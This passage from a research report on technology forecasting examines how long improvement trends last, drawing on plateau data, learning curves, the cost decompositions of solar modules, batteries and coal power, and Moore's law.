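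They kept six word stems, those of "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They rejected "problem" because only 58% of its uses described an interaction, and "parasitic" because it never appeared in 12 of the domains. They then counted the six stems in the titles, abstracts, background sections and summaries of about 100 highly cited patents per domain, and expressed the total per 100,000 words.

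Aircraft, electric power transmission and flywheels had the highest word counts, and CT scanners, superconductors and MRI scanners the lowest. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so domains with fewer signs of interaction tended to improve faster. To check that a few domains did not account for this correlation, Basnet and Magee drew 20 random groups of 14 domains and found correlations between 0.41 and 0.81.

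A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. Basnet and Magee expected no more than a moderate correlation, because their theory has a second factor, how performance changes with the size of a design, which they did not measure. The word count is also a rough measure of how much parts interact, since aircraft patents may mention failure more often because failure in the air is dangerous. The causation could also run the other way if engineers in slow fields write more about obstacles. The random groups don't help with either problem, because they all use the same word counts.

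An MRI scanner is a composite of a powerful magnet, radio equipment and software, but its patents contain few of the words counted as signs of interaction. If the word count is a fair measure, a machine can have many parts but few interactions, and the interactions matter more for how fast it improves. The study can't show how long progress lasts, because Basnet and Magee gave each domain a single constant rate of improvement for 1976 to 2013.

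The cost of a wider system can also fall faster than the cost of its parts, as in wind power. Ferioli and colleagues report learning rates of 7% per doubling of production for a turbine, 9% for an installed turbine and 13% for a unit of electricity. After ten doublings at these rates, a turbine would cost 48% of its original price, an installed turbine 39% and a unit of electricity 25%.

The electricity figure reflects more kinds of improvement. A kilowatt-hour gets cheaper if turbines cost less, if installing or maintaining them costs less, or if each turbine produces more power. If the 9% and 13% rates both hold, electricity must get about 4% cheaper with each doubling, on top of the fall in the cost of installed turbines. Even if turbines stopped getting cheaper, higher output or cheaper maintenance could keep the cost of electricity falling.

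The evidence for this is thin, though. The manufacturing rate is an average of seven learning curves and the installation rate an average of eight, from different manufacturers, models and countries, and the electricity curves cover only Denmark and Germany. The two-part formula that Ferioli and colleagues fitted to gas turbines gives the opposite result, and they conclude that one can't generally calculate the overall learning rate from the rates of the parts. They also expect wind costs to rise when developers run out of windy sites, however many parts a turbine has.

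### How often progress stops

*Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, is the most direct attempt to count interruptions. The group looked for visible changes in the trend in eleven long data series. It found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which averaged 21 years.

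| Measure | Start of each plateau (length in years) |
|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1940 (30) |
| Pulling force of locomotives | 1955 (10) |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10) |
| Record altitude reached by people | 1935 (16), 1970 (53) |
| Record land speed | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
| Record height of structures | 1963 (46) |
| Record superconducting temperature | 1988 (27) |
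| Record energy of particle accelerators | 1935 (5), 1960 (20) |
| Record light intensity | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Record capacity and distance of optical fibre | 1985 (5) |
| Record bridge span | 1937 (45) |

The count has several weaknesses. AI Impacts judged the series by eye, without a statistical test. In the two accelerator entries, progress slowed a great deal but did not stop. Eight of the eleven measures are records, which stay flat until somebody breaks them, so they show more plateaus than an average over all products would. At least three plateaus, those of tractors, altitude and the last one for steam plants, were still going on when the data ended, so their full length is unknown.

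Even so, the list counts against the idea that having many parts protects a technology from long stalls. Engineers can improve a tractor's engine, transmission and tyres separately, yet tractor fuel efficiency stayed flat for 30 years. Progress in steam plants stalled three times in 50 years. Superconducting temperature, a property of a single material, had one plateau in 110 years. Eleven series can't establish that single technologies do better, but none is a clear example of many parts preventing a plateau.

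Some of the explanations AI Impacts offers have little to do with parts. Cheap fuel may have reduced the reward for making tractors more efficient, and the Second World War changed research priorities. Such a stall can affect every part at once. Another explanation comes from the engineer Devendra Sahal, who thought that technologies develop around a basic design, and that progress stops when engineers have found the best version of that design and starts again when a new one replaces it. Lasers fit this account fairly well. They raised the record for light intensity by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and then the record did not rise for the next 19 years.

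If progress normally comes in steps, many plateaus are long waits between improvements. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) used this idea to build a forecasting model called Step And Wait. It separately estimates how large the next improvement will be and how long it will take to arrive, using both the technology's own history and the histories of other technologies. They used 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, computer memory, monitors and car batteries, and recorded the best performance of any product on sale.

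To test the model, they hid the last five years of each record and forecast them. The typical forecast from Step And Wait was off by a factor of about 1.2, against 1.6 for an exponential trend. Assuming no improvement did almost as well as Step And Wait, with a factor of 1.3. When they added information such as a technology's year of introduction and its number of rivals, the factor fell to about 1.14 for Step And Wait and 1.35 for the exponential trend.

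The two studies measure different things, so this result need not contradict the good results for Moore's law in the cost data. Nagy and colleagues used costs, which many small savings can lower. Sood and colleagues tracked a single quality of the best product on the market, such as the resolution of a monitor, and this often doesn't change for years. A forecaster who follows the best available AI model is doing something more like what Sood and colleagues did.

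The typical wait between improvements varies widely between technologies. The model predicts that magnetic storage will improve by about 40% every 15 months, optical storage 3.6-fold every 11 years, and incandescent lamps by about 12% every 20 years. Three years without progress would be ordinary for optical storage but very unusual for magnetic storage. Both kinds of storage are composite systems, with a recording surface, a head and a motor, so having several parts doesn't guarantee short waits.

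Newer evidence on electronic components comes from *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026), which used 1.74 million product records from two distributors. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, the paper tracked the level reached by the best 1% of products. It defined a substantial advance as a rise of more than 26% between one observed year and the next. It found that 77.8% of the runs of such advances lasted a single year.

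They also looked at three-year windows that began with an advance, and found that the first year supplied 79.3% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Part of this result follows from the method, because the first year of each window must contain a large gain and the next two need not. The single-year runs are better evidence that individual components improve in bursts.

A technology made of many such components could still improve smoothly if the bursts came at different times. The usual long-run data can't show whether this happens. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) explains that researchers estimate long-term rates from the record performance of an entire technological domain, not from single companies, product generations or components. The many findings of steady exponential improvement in domains therefore don't show that any one component improved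 steadily.

### Trends that outlast their technologies

The longest trends on record are for functions, such as storing information, that a series of different technologies has performed. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) covers six measures of storage, transmission and computing, three of them per unit of cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The storage series runs from punched cards through magnetic tape and magnetic disks to optical disks, and the computing series runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

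All six measures improved faster than exponentially, meaning that their doubling times got shorter. Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant rate of improvement in every case, but they could not tell whether the trend was a continuously accelerating curve or two exponential periods, the second faster than the first. Both fit the past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. The accelerating curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which is physically impossible, so if it is the right description, the trend must break at some point.

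These series are the best evidence that progress can continue for more than a century, but they mostly show one method replacing another. They also include only record-setting points, so they omit technologies that stalled below the record. A composite technology may also keep improving if engineers can replace its parts one at a time, but the data don't distinguish replacing parts from replacing the whole machine.

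AI forecasters have had no such evidence and have had to assume how long a trend will last. In 2022 the research organisation Epoch AI projected the training compute of the largest AI models, which had doubled about every six months since around 2010. It gave weights of 75%, 20% and 5% to the fast trend lasting another 8, 12 or 18 years, for a weighted average of a little over nine years. When the fast trend ended, compute would keep growing, but at its earlier rate of doubling about every 20 months.

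These durations came from an argument about money. Training compute is spending multiplied by the computing that a dollar buys, and doubling it every six months means growing it fourfold a year. In the most pessimistic scenario, the cost of computing takes 12 years to fall tenfold, so a dollar buys about 1.2 times as much each year as the year before. Spending then has to more than triple every year to keep up the trend, and it can't grow faster than the economy for long. Faster progress in hardware postpones the limit but doesn't remove it. This argument identifies a bottleneck in one of two factors that are multiplied together, and it doesn't rely on an average from the history of other technologies.

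In the three scenarios, the fast trend lasts 20, 24 or 30 years, counting from 2010. The average period of progress in the AI Impacts list is 20 years, but individual periods range from 5 to 78 years, so the similar average is only weak support for the forecast.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would compare how long trends last in technologies with different numbers and kinds of parts. Counting every component is not enough, because the count depends on how finely one divides a machine, and because a part with a tiny share of the cost can't keep the whole improving. A more useful count would include only parts that improve by different means and that each account for, say, at least a tenth of the cost or of the recent improvement. The people classifying the technologies should also record whether the parts' contributions add or multiply, whether the parts can replace one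 another, and how strongly they interact. They should do this without seeing the performance curve, because knowing that a technology has stalled may tempt them to find a bottleneck in it.

The existing databases contain little data suited to this test. Of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's tests, 39 are chemicals such as polystyrene and ammonia, and only a handful are machines with clearly separate parts. Many of the chemical records stop around 1970 because they come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, and the trends may have continued for decades afterwards.

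Survivorship bias is a larger problem. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten years of unbroken data in the same unit, which excluded any product that disappeared after eight years or changed too much to compare. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant. This suited their aim of forecasting technologies that are improving, but a study of how long progress lasts would have to include all 66. The 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity and gas-fired power plants, which are complicated systems, as well as corn and crude oil. Ferioli and colleagues add that published learning curves usually leave out the last stages of a product's life, which is when a trend would end.

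Medical statisticians face a similar problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they count each of those patients as having survived for at least the length of the trial. A researcher could likewise count a technology's 20-year record without a stall as a trend of at least 20 years. This would help with records that stop too early, but not with technologies that never entered the database.

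The test must also distinguish a technology from the function it serves. A record of all lighting will probably show a longer trend than a record of incandescent lamps, because it includes the switch to LEDs, and a coder might wrongly attribute the extra years to a larger number of parts. Each record should therefore follow either one design or one function. It should also include the date when engineers replaced any single part, as when a computer gets a new kind of storage, because such replacements are one of the main ways a composite technology might keep improving for longer than a single one.

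The researcher then needs a rule for when a trend has ended. A fixed rule such as "five years without improvement" would mistake ordinary noise in solar module data for the end of a trend, and would miss a marked slowdown in transistors if they still improved a little each year. Error bars like Farmer and Lafond's would let the researcher apply the same standard of evidence to both. The result also depends on the type of curve fitted. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods, sorts growth curves into S-curves, exponential laws and experience curves. A researcher who fits S-curves to every record will find a ceiling in all of them.

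A comparison of composite and single technologies would also have to account for age, competition and research spending, since differences in these could produce a false result. Sood and colleagues found that newer technologies improve in larger steps with shorter waits between them, and that steps become smaller and waits longer as the number of competing technologies rises. Many composite products are recent, and some have attracted a great deal of research money.

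A study would also need many trends that have ended. Even if composite technologies were half as likely as single ones to stall in any given year, a study with equal numbers of both would need about 65 observed endings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual rule for comparing survival times. The eleven series from AI Impacts contain 18 endings, and several of those come from the same technology.

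## What kept solar panels and batteries getting cheaper, and why did coal power stop?

Jessika Trancik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several co-authors studied why the costs of solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and American coal power changed. For each technology, they wrote an equation that gives the cost from measurable quantities, such as the thickness of a slice of silicon or the price of a ton of coal. Then they worked out how much each quantity had contributed to the change in cost. Solar panels and batteries got much cheaper over the periods they studied. Coal power got 90% cheaper between 1902 and 1970, but by 2006 it cost 57% more than in 1970.

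### The cost of a solar module

A solar module, the panel on a roof, holds several dozen cells behind a sheet of glass. Manufacturers make each cell from a wafer, a thin slice that they saw from a block of silicon. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, write the cost per watt as

C = α / (σ · A · η · y) × [A · v · ρ · p + A · c + P · (K/K₀)^(−b)]

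The square brackets contain three costs for each wafer:

- Silicon costs A · v · ρ · p, where A is the wafer's area, v is the thickness of silicon used up in making it (including waste), ρ is silicon's density and p is its price.
- Other materials, such as glass, frames and metal pastes, cost c per unit of area.
- Labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment cost P per wafer in a factory of a reference size K₀. K is the actual size of the factory and b is 0.27, so doubling the size lowers these costs by about 17% per wafer.

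The fraction in front converts cost per wafer into cost per watt. σ is the strength of sunlight, 0.1 watts per square centimetre. The efficiency η is the share of that sunlight the module turns into electricity, and the yield y is the share of production that isn't faulty. α corrects for the gaps between cells.

The three costs in the brackets are added together, and efficiency and yield scale the whole sum. A 10% rise in efficiency therefore lowers every cost by about 9%. A 10% fall in the price of silicon lowers only the silicon cost, which reduces the total by 3.7% at 1980's cost proportions and by 1.4% at 2012's.

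Between 1980 and 2012 the cost of solar modules fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars, about 27-fold. Efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2%, a factor of 1.9, and yield rose from 75% to 95%, a factor of 1.27. Together these gains cut the cost per watt by a factor of about 2.4. The remaining factor of 11 came from cheaper materials and manufacturing for each square centimetre of module.

The cost of silicon fell the most. In 1980 a wafer was 500 micrometres thick and manufacturers wasted 80% of the silicon, so each wafer took as much silicon as a slab 2.5 millimetres thick. By 2012 wafers were 180 micrometres thick and manufacturers wasted 55%, so each took as much as a 0.4-millimetre slab. The price of purified silicon fell from $126 to $26 per kilogram over the same period. This made the silicon needed for a square centimetre of wafer about 30 times cheaper. Because cells also became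 more efficient and yields rose, the silicon needed for a watt became more than 70 times cheaper. Silicon's share of the module's cost fell from 37% to 14%.

The other two costs fell less, about 7-fold per unit of area for other materials and 10-fold for running the factory. Typical factories grew from making 1 megawatt of modules a year to making 1,000. Wafers became 2.7 times larger, which spread the cost of handling each one over more power.

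### The leading causes changed

The share of the fall in module cost attributed to efficiency depends on which cost the efficiency gain is applied to. Doubling efficiency saves $14.50 per watt when a module costs $29 per watt, but only $1 when it costs $2. Kavlak and her co-authors applied each change to a kind of average cost for the period, which makes the contributions add up exactly to the total fall. A negative contribution means that the factor raised the cost.

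| Cause | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per wafer | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% |

Efficiency was the largest cause of falling solar module costs before 2001 and the fourth largest afterwards, as its growth slowed from about 2.3% a year to 1.4%. But module costs fell faster after 2001, by 11.4% a year compared with 8.9% before, mostly because factories became much larger. One part of this composite technology took over as another slowed. Kavlak and her co-authors suggest that solar costs fell fairly steadily because the improvements were spread over many variables.

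The three dates leave out a silicon shortage between 2005 and 2008, when silicon prices surged. The percentages also depend on the model. For 1980 to 2001, an earlier analysis by Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the cost decline to factory size, compared with 8% in the later study. The results differ partly because Nemet assumed that every cost falls as factories grow and left out non-silicon materials. The later study includes more of the module, so its figures are probably more accurate, but such a large disagreement about the same years shows how uncertain these percentages are.

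The equation also helps to find the next bottleneck. By 2012 non-silicon materials made up 51% of the cost, up from 29% in 2001, because their cost had fallen by only about 6.6% a year, more slowly than the rest. If each of the three costs had kept falling at its 2001–2012 rate, the yearly fall in the total would have slowed from about 10% towards 6.6%. Raising yield from 95% to 100% would have saved only another 5%.

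That slowdown hadn't begun by 2019. The price series in Our World in Data reached $0.38 that year, a fall of about 14% a year from the 2012 cost of $1.08. Comparing a price with a cost is rough, but it suggests that at least one of the three costs started falling faster.

### Improvements from other industries

Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, looked for the specific inventions behind these changes. They started from a longer equation covering a complete home solar system, including the inverter (which converts the current for household use), wiring, mounting, permits and installation. For each variable, they searched the literature for innovations since 1970 that had changed it, then asked industry experts what was missing. They found 81 innovations, about half of them in modules.

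Many of the ideas came from other industries. Chip makers had already worked out how to grow large, pure silicon crystals by pulling a seed crystal out of molten silicon. The pastes used to print metal contacts onto a cell came from the makers of electronic circuits, and other ideas came from metallurgy and the oil industry. Solar companies usually had to adapt what they borrowed. Most of the available pastes didn't suit a silicon surface, for example, so researchers had to develop new ones.

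In the 1980s manufacturers began to cut silicon blocks with wire saws instead of circular blades. Kavlak and colleagues estimated that this change alone could lower the cost of a module from $29 to $24 per watt, with everything else kept at 1980 values. Using less silicon accounted for 88% of the reduction, and faster production for the rest. The estimate assumes a wire saw that works well. Early versions cut thin wafers slowly, and the thin wafers broke more easily, which lowered the yield. Until the mid-1990s the wire and other supplies also cost more than those for the old saw.

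The list doesn't show how much each source contributed, because it counts a new crystal-growing method the same as a small change in an inverter. The researchers also warn that it is incomplete and that they consulted few experts. The 2018 study gives a rough upper limit on the contribution from outside the solar industry. If all of the gains from silicon prices, wafer size and general factory costs came from outside, they would account for 23% of the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012.

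Relying on another industry's supplies can also raise prices. Until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers mostly used wafers that chip makers had rejected. Around 2006 they began to need more silicon than the chip industry did, and the price spike followed. It ended when silicon producers expanded. Before 2000 more than 80% of those producers' output had gone to chips, but by 2012 about 90% went into solar cells.

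The costs of a solar system other than the module have fallen more slowly. They include permits and electricians' work, which factories can't mass-produce, and only a few of the 81 innovations dealt with costs like these. As modules get cheaper, these costs make up a larger share of what a homeowner pays.

### Are solar prices levelling off?

European solar module prices fell by between 1.1% and 3.6% in September 2026, depending on the type (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *European PV module prices inch downwards in September*). They rose in October after two months of falls (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October*).

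Changes of this size are almost no evidence of the long-run trend. Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar imply that prices normally fall by a little under 1% a month, with random monthly movements of about 4% if these are independent from month to month.

Prices in the United States rose much more. Casey (2026), in *‘Wait-and-see’ approach driving stability in US module prices, according to Anza*, put the median price of a module assembled there at $0.30 per watt in July. *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%* (Casey, 2026) reported that by September the median price of imported modules had risen by more than 40% since the government imposed new tariffs. In December, *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* (2026) described prices as rising across major markets even though factories worldwide could make more modules than buyers wanted. Tariffs raise what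 importers pay without making modules harder to produce, so the American figures are poor evidence about the technology.

Chinese manufacturers' export prices are more informative. Shanghai Metals Market's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) reports that weak demand and the sale of old stock pushed prices down in July. Material and production costs then rose in China, and in August manufacturers raised their asking prices and turned down some low-priced orders. At the end of September, export prices for a standard type of module were above their August low but below their early July level.

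This looks like a market swing. Prices include a profit margin that shrinks and grows with demand, which is why the 2018 study used costs. The rise in material costs deserves more attention because it affects the bracketed part of the equation, but solar manufacturers have been through a worse rise before. The rise would point to a lasting slowdown if efficiency, material use and factory costs also stopped improving for several years.

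### Batteries

The price of lithium-ion cells, the units that make up a battery pack, has fallen by about 97% since the first ones went on sale in 1991. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) explains part of that fall. It compares cells from 1995–2000 with cells from 2010–2015, between which the cost of making them fell 74%, from about $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour of storage. MIT News, however, presented the paper's percentages as explaining the whole 97% fall.

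A cell stores energy by moving lithium between two electrodes, the cathode and the anode. The equation adds up the cost of the electrode materials, the liquid between the electrodes, the metal foils, the separating film, the can, and running the factory, then divides the total by the energy the cell holds. To keep the comparison fair, Ziegler and his co-authors looked only at cylindrical cells of one standard size, built to hold as much energy as possible.

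Packing more charge into the same can accounted for 38% of the fall in cost, the largest share. A cell's cathode could hold 1.7 ampere-hours in the late 1990s and 3.1 in the early 2010s, so the cost of the can, foils and labour was spread over nearly twice as much energy. Cheaper cathode materials contributed another 18%, and lower factory costs 14%. Cells also went from using 84% of their cathode's capacity to using 95%, which contributed 9.5%. Most of the rest came from cheaper anodes, electrolytes and separators. Manufacturers also used more foil, which raised the cost by about 2.5%.

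The 38% is fairly reliable, since it stayed between 34% and 43% when Ziegler and colleagues varied their data within plausible limits. The 14% for factory costs could be anywhere from 1% to 26%. The starting cost is the least certain figure. Cells sold for an average of $2,140 per kilowatt-hour in 1995–2000, far more than the estimated cost of $810, and the researchers think their early data mostly describe cells from near the end of that period.

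They attribute 54% of the fall to research and development, 30% to larger-scale production and purchasing, and only 2% to learning from routine production. Almost all of the research contribution came from chemistry and materials science, which accounted for about half of the total fall in cost. For example, researchers found that they could replace some of the cobalt in the original lithium cobalt oxide cathode with nickel, manganese or aluminium, which cost less and improved performance for some uses.

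Manufacturers could often put a new cathode material into an existing cell design without changing everything else. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that batteries therefore have low design complexity, as McNerney and colleagues' model defines it, and that this may explain why batteries improved so quickly, but they haven't tested the idea.

### The forecast of a floor under battery prices

If materials make up much of a battery's cost, its price can't fall far below what they cost. Hsieh, Pan and colleagues (2019) used this limit in *Learning only buys you so much* to criticise forecasts that extended a single learning curve. One such model, combined with their own projection of production, gave a 2030 price of $33 per kilowatt-hour, less than they expected the materials to cost. Randall Field, who directed an MIT research group on transport, made the same objection in MIT Technology Review.

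The formula that Hsieh and colleagues used for the price of a pack has the same two parts as the one that Ferioli and colleagues fitted to gas turbines, but its floor can move:

price = (P₀ − M₀) · (V/V₀)^(−b) + M

P₀ is the starting price of the pack, and V/V₀ is the growth in cumulative production. M₀ and M are the starting and current costs of the pack's active materials, which store the charge. The part of the price above the material cost has a learning rate of 16.5%. A second equation of the same form gives M, with the cost of the minerals as its floor and a learning rate of 3.5%.

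In 2015 active materials made up 12% of the price of a battery pack, so a doubling of production would cut the price by about 14.5% if material costs stayed the same. Hsieh and colleagues expected materials to make up about half of the price by 2030, when the same doubling would cut it by less than 8%. They forecast pack prices of $143 per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and $124 in 2030, in 2017 dollars. They thought packs with nickel-manganese-cobalt cathodes were unlikely to get below $100, the price at which they believed electric cars could compete without subsidies.

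The blog post *Batteries and Learning Curves* compares old forecasts with actual prices, and the price in 2024 was already below the $143 that the MIT group forecast for 2025. The gap is larger after adjusting for inflation, because the forecast was in 2017 dollars. The post is wrong to say the MIT group thought prices could never fall below $143, because the group expected a lower price by 2030.

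The idea of a floor was sound, but the floor's height depended on two assumptions. One was that the price of cobalt would rise by $13.30 per kilogram every year after 2016. With mineral prices fixed at their 2016 level, the same model gives $93 in 2030, but Hsieh and colleagues thought that very unlikely because the price of cobalt had more than tripled since then. The other was that manufacturers would stay with nickel-manganese-cobalt cathodes. Lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper cathode material without nickel or cobalt, was already on the market, but they assumed that Chinese manufacturers would keep moving away from it because it stores less energy per kilogram.

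The average price of all packs can therefore fall below the forecast without refuting it if buyers switch to cheaper chemistries, so a fair test would use prices for nickel-manganese-cobalt packs alone. Hsieh and colleagues recommended such a switch. They compared 24 combinations of electrodes and found that materials cost $53 to $57 per kilowatt-hour for the nickel-manganese-cobalt types and about $14 for lithium-sulphur batteries. Lithium-sulphur batteries were still under development and lost their capacity quickly, so manufacturers couldn't yet take advantage of the cheaper materials.

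### Coal

The cost of coal power has the same additive form. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, James McNerney, Doyne Farmer and Trancik split the cost of a kilowatt-hour in the United States from 1882 to 2006 into three parts:

cost = O + (coal + transport) / (d · η) + (construction × r) / (u × 8,760)

O is the cost of operation and maintenance. The second term is the cost of fuel. In it, coal and transport are prices per ton, d is the energy in a ton of coal, and η is the share of that energy that the plant turns into electricity. The third term spreads the cost of building the plant over the electricity it produces. The factor r is the yearly repayment on each dollar borrowed, u is the share of its capacity that the plant uses, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

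Efficiency matters less for coal power than for a solar module because it divides only the cost of fuel in the coal equation, but every cost in the solar equation.

Even so, rising efficiency was the main reason that coal power got cheaper. Between 1902 and 1970 the cost fell by about 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2006 money, and efficiency accounted for 55% of the fall. Another 26% came from running plants for more hours of the day, since early power stations mostly supplied street lighting and stood idle much of the time. Cheaper construction contributed 12% and cheaper operation and maintenance 11%, while the price of coal rose slightly.

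The first plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. The average reached 32–34% by the 1960s, then stopped rising. A typical steam cycle has a theoretical limit of about 46%, which depends on its temperatures and pressures. Losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce this to about 70% of its value, or 32%. Most of these components already worked at 92% to 97% efficiency, and the boiler at 87%. Perfect components would have cut fuel use per unit of electricity by only 30%, when it had already fallen by more than 90%.

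Hotter, higher-pressure steam would have raised the theoretical limit on efficiency, but with rapidly diminishing returns. American utilities had not reached a physical limit, since average efficiency kept growing in Europe and Japan after it stopped growing in the United States. They presumably judged that more efficient plants would add more to construction costs than they would save in coal. The possible gains were small in any case, since raising efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by 23%.

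Once efficiency stopped rising, the cost of fuel mostly followed the price of coal, which had no long-term trend in 130 years of data. The researchers couldn't reject the hypothesis that the price followa random walk. They attribute this to coal being traded as a commodity. If its price were going to fall predictably, traders would bet on the fall, and their trades would remove the pattern. Cheaper mining could still lower the price, but the need to dig less accessible coal may have cancelled the gains from better methods.

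Construction accounts for 87.5% of the rise in the cost of coal-fired electricity between 1970 and 2006. Construction costs had fallen to about a fifth of their 1908 level by 1970, then doubled by 1987. New laws required plants to install pollution-control equipment. For plants built between 1960 and 1980, the economists Paul Joskow and Nancy Rose estimated that sulphur scrubbers added about 15% to construction costs and cooling towers about 6%. New plants were also smaller for a while and took longer to build, but much of the increase remains unexplained. Coal prices raised the cost of power by 64% between 1968 and 1978, but they came down again and made almost no difference over the whole period.

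Fuel therefore didn't make coal power more expensive, but it limits how cheap coal power can become. By 2006 fuel and construction each made up a little under half of its cost. Even if construction costs had started falling again and reached zero, more than half of the cost would have remained, and it would have varied with the price of coal. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik call this a "fluctuating floor".

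### Using less of the expensive input

All three technologies depended on an expensive material, and manufacturers learned to reduce their use of it by different amounts. The table compares these materials. The amounts of silicon and cathode material per unit of output are calculated from the data in the two studies.

| | Expensive input | Amount per unit of output | Price of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
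| Solar modules, 1980–2012 | Purified silicon | 86 → 6 grams per watt | $126 → $26 per kilogram |
| Battery cells, late 1990s to early 2010s | Active cathode material | 2.4 → 1.6 kilograms per kilowatt-hour | $87 → $40 per kilogram |
| Coal power, 1966–2006 | Coal | Up by about a fifth in weight | No long-term trend |

Power plants burned more coal by weight per kilowatt-hour because their efficiency was flat and the coal contained less energy per pound. Utilities had partly switched to lower-sulphur coal to meet pollution rules, and some types of it contain less energy.

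Silicon and coal both come out of the ground, but most of the cost of solar-grade silicon comes from processing, which engineers can improve. Battery makers could also change materials, and the price per kilogram in the table fell partly because cathodes came to contain less cobalt. Coal plants can't switch fuels and still produce coal power. Utilities could replace them with another source of electricity, such as solar modules, which need no fuel, but that would make electricity cheaper without making coal power cheaper.

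Batteries are the least settled of the three cases. Cathode material got cheaper a little more slowly than the rest of the cell, so its share of the cell's cost rose from 29% to 34%. Its metals are traded commodities, like coal. Whether battery prices stop falling depends on how soon manufacturers can switch to another cheap chemistry.

Growth in demand may also explain why solar panels and batteries kept getting cheaper. In the 2018 solar study, Kavlak and her co-authors estimate that policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, led to about 60% of the fall in module costs, through larger factories, private research and manufacturing experience. The typical solar factory grew a thousandfold, and the typical battery factory grew more than fourfold. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of growth from that of replaceable materials, especially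 since the cases were chosen after their outcomes were known. But growth alone would not have removed the floor on the cost of coal power, because building more coal plants doesn't make each plant burn less coal.

A forecaster in 1965 could have predicted part of the reason coal power would stop getting cheaper. Its cost had been falling for more than sixty years, and extrapolating the total would have predicted further declines. But over half of the fall had come from efficiency gains, and calculating the remaining energy losses would have shown that efficiency could contribute little more. That calculation would not have predicted the doubling of construction costs, which came from new laws and from changes in the building industry that nobody has fully explained.

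## What happened to computer chips when some kinds of progress ended?

In 1975, Gordon Moore divided a trend in computer chips into parts, estimated how much further each part could go, and concluded that progress would slow. A forecaster could have done the same for coal power in 1965.

### Moore's forecast by parts

Moore's earlier forecast, from 1965, was a plain extrapolation. The number of components on the most complex chips had doubled every year since 1959, and he extended the line to 1975. That turned out about right. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors that multiply:

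- Chips had grown about 20-fold in area, because manufacturers had reduced the defects that ruin large chips.
- Engineers had learned to print finer lines, which fitted about 32 times as many components into the same area.
- The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had found ways to shrink the idle areas that separate and connect the components.

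Moore saw no reason for chips to stop growing or circuit lines to stop shrinking in the next several years. But there was little left to gain from cleverer design, because the densest chip of 1975, a memory made of charge-coupled devices (CCDs), already packed its components side by side with almost no space between them. Moore expected better design to add at most another factor of four, and forecast that by 1980 the number of components per chip would be doubling about every two years.

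Larger chips had supplied 4.3 doublings, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.6, for a total of about 16 in 16 years. Without cleverness, 9.3 doublings remain, or one every 21 months. Moore didn't trust the data enough to be that precise, so he treated cleverness as half of the growth and arrived at one doubling every two years.

Twenty years later, Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, compared his forecast with what had happened and found that the 21-month line fitted better than the one he had published. The most advanced memory chip of the mid-1990s stored 64 megabits, about 4,000 times as much as the 16-kilobit chip of 1975, a doubling every 20 months. If the old trend had continued, the increase would have been a millionfold.

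Moore had predicted that the slope would change after five years, but it changed at once. He had expected a delay because he knew that Intel had two larger CCD memories on the way, which would have kept the old trend going for a while. Intel never sold them. Engineers discovered that stray particles from a chip's packaging could erase stored bits, and CCDs were especially sensitive to this. Moore blamed his mistake on "too much information" about the near future.

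Larger chips also contributed less in the long run than Moore expected. Burg and Ausubel find that the area of leading Fairchild and Intel chips doubled every 8.3 years between 1959 and 2013, whereas in Moore's data it had doubled every 3.7 years. This helps explain why, in their data, the number of transistors per chip doubled only every 25 months in the later period. The published figure of two years was closer to this rate than 21 months was, but for a reason Moore hadn't given.

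The method worked well because cleverness had a measurable limit, since wasted space can't fall below zero. Other ways of dividing the trend would have been less useful. For example, Mollick (2006) lists technical innovation as a fourth factor, separate from cleverness, and nobody can measure how much innovation is left.

### Why clock speeds stalled

A processor works in steps, and an internal clock sets how many steps it takes per second. The first IBM personal computer, in 1981, ran at about 5 million steps per second, or 5 megahertz. By 2000 processors ran at about 2 gigahertz, 400 times faster. Within a few years clock speeds levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz.

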